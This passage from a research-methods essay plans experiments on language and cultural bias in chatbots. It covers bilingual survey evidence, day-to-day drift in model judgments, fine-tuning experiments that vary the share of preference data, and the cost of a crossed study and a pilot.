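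But an average can stay the same while individuals change their answers. Zavala-Rojas (2018), in *Exploring Language Effects in Cross-cultural Survey Research*, had 255 bilingual people in the Netherlands answer political questions in Dutch and then in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish. On an 11-point scale, average satisfaction with politics and the economy was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language. That difference of 0.26 is less than half of the 0.55 she set as the threshold for a relevant difference. Yet the correlations between people's attitudes in the two languages, after correction for measurement error, were only 0.64 to 0.79. Dutch always came first, and no group answered in the same language twice, so some of the inconsistency may come from answering the questions a second time rather than from changing language.

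A better experiment would randomly assign bilingual Jordanians to answer first in Arabic or English, then in the other language some weeks later. Another group would answer twice in the same language, to measure how much people's answers change without a change of language. If individuals' coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, comparing the first answers with a standard error of 0.137 takes about 350 people per language. Bilingual Jordanians are probably more educated than average, so their position can't represent the country's, but the researcher can compare their average shift between languages with the model's.

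### Changes from day to day

If a researcher asks the questions in English one week and in Arabic the next, a change to the model could look like an effect of language. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured such changes from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, Vasilyev asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5 to score 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to 5, always in a new chat. He also had them rate 15 hypothetical reforms.

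When a chatbot scored the same action twice on the same day, the two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. The average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger for scores given on consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed every day, although his design can't fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of a day passing. For scores given 25 days apart, the difference was only another 0.06 to 0.14 points larger for every chatbot except Mistral, where it rose from 0.67 to about 1.0.

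These figures describe single answers, and averages over many questions and wordings would move less if the changes were random. The more serious problem is a change in the service that shifts many answers together, and Vasilyev found three:

- Mistral moved his account to a new system halfway through the month. The scores became milder, and confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale.
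- On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. The share of zeros, normally 0.2% to 2.5%, rose to 8% and 14%.

A user would have seen little or no sign of these changes. Vasilyev used one English prompt for each set of items and asked about the effects of policies rather than personal values, so the day-to-day changes may not be the same size on the map.

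The crossed study should therefore use models with fixed version numbers and include open-weight models, whose parameters the researcher can store. Each day, it should test all languages and conditions in random order and repeat the same small set of questions. If the answers to these questions change suddenly, the researcher can analyse the days before and after the change separately. The second run after 25 days would show whether the differences between languages last.

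### Training models to test the cause

Even a perfect crossed study could only describe the cultural bias of existing models. To find out what causes it, researchers have to change the training and measure again. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) shows one way to do this. The study took three open-weight base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained copies of each on questions with answers that reflected the opinions of two groups. From copy to copy, the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while everything else stayed the same.

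For the cultural lean, the two groups could be Finns and Jordanians who choose between replies to the same everyday questions. Five mixtures, from all Finnish to all Jordanian choices, would be enough to show a trend. Each mixture would have an English and an Arabic version with the same content, and the researcher would repeat each training run three times because training is partly random. With three base models, this gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 90 trained models. Asking each model 40 questions in 12 wordings, in both English and Arabic, would give 86,400 answers, which the researcher can generate on her own computers.

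If people's preferences cause the lean, the models should move steadily towards Jordan as the share of Jordanian choices rises. Testing the models trained on the English data in Arabic would also show whether the effect spreads fully between the two languages, as Weeber and colleagues found it did for political opinions between Western European languages.

A second experiment would test the effect of the text a model learns from before fine-tuning. The researcher would continue to train copies of one base model on the same total amount of text, with 10%, 30% or 50% of it in Arabic, and then give all copies identical fine-tuning. One version would use Arabic translations of English text, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of what Arabic speakers write. Continued training only approximates training from scratch, because the base model has already learned from a great deal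 of English. Training from scratch would avoid this problem but be much more expensive, and either way the results might not hold for the largest models.

### Calls, costs and what to do first

The crossed study has 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 conditions. With 40 survey questions, 12 wordings and two runs, each model gives 92,160 answers. The ten requests for advice add 11,520 answers per model, so six models need 622,080 calls. Having three judge models score every piece of advice takes another 207,360 calls, for a total of about 830,000, or two and a half times the number of answers in the eleven-language experiment. The human samples would probably take longer to collect than the models' answers.

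Much smaller studies could show whether large experiments are worthwhile. In Messing's safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by a projected 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would reduce it by only a further 5% at 120 times the original cost.

The cheapest useful step is to check the Arabic survey by literal back-translation, which takes 120 calls per model for the ten map questions in 12 wordings. Any translation errors need fixing before anyone pays for a larger experiment. A pilot could then combine English and Arabic with three cues (none, Jordan and Finland) and all three types of conversation. With ten questions, 12 wordings and two runs, the pilot would need 4,320 answers per model, or about 13,000 for three models.

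The researcher should state in the preregistration how the pilot will shape the full study. If the interaction between language and conversation stays within 0.4 units for all three models, the researcher could run the longer conversations only in Arabic and use the freed resources to test more languages. Otherwise, the researcher should run them in every language.
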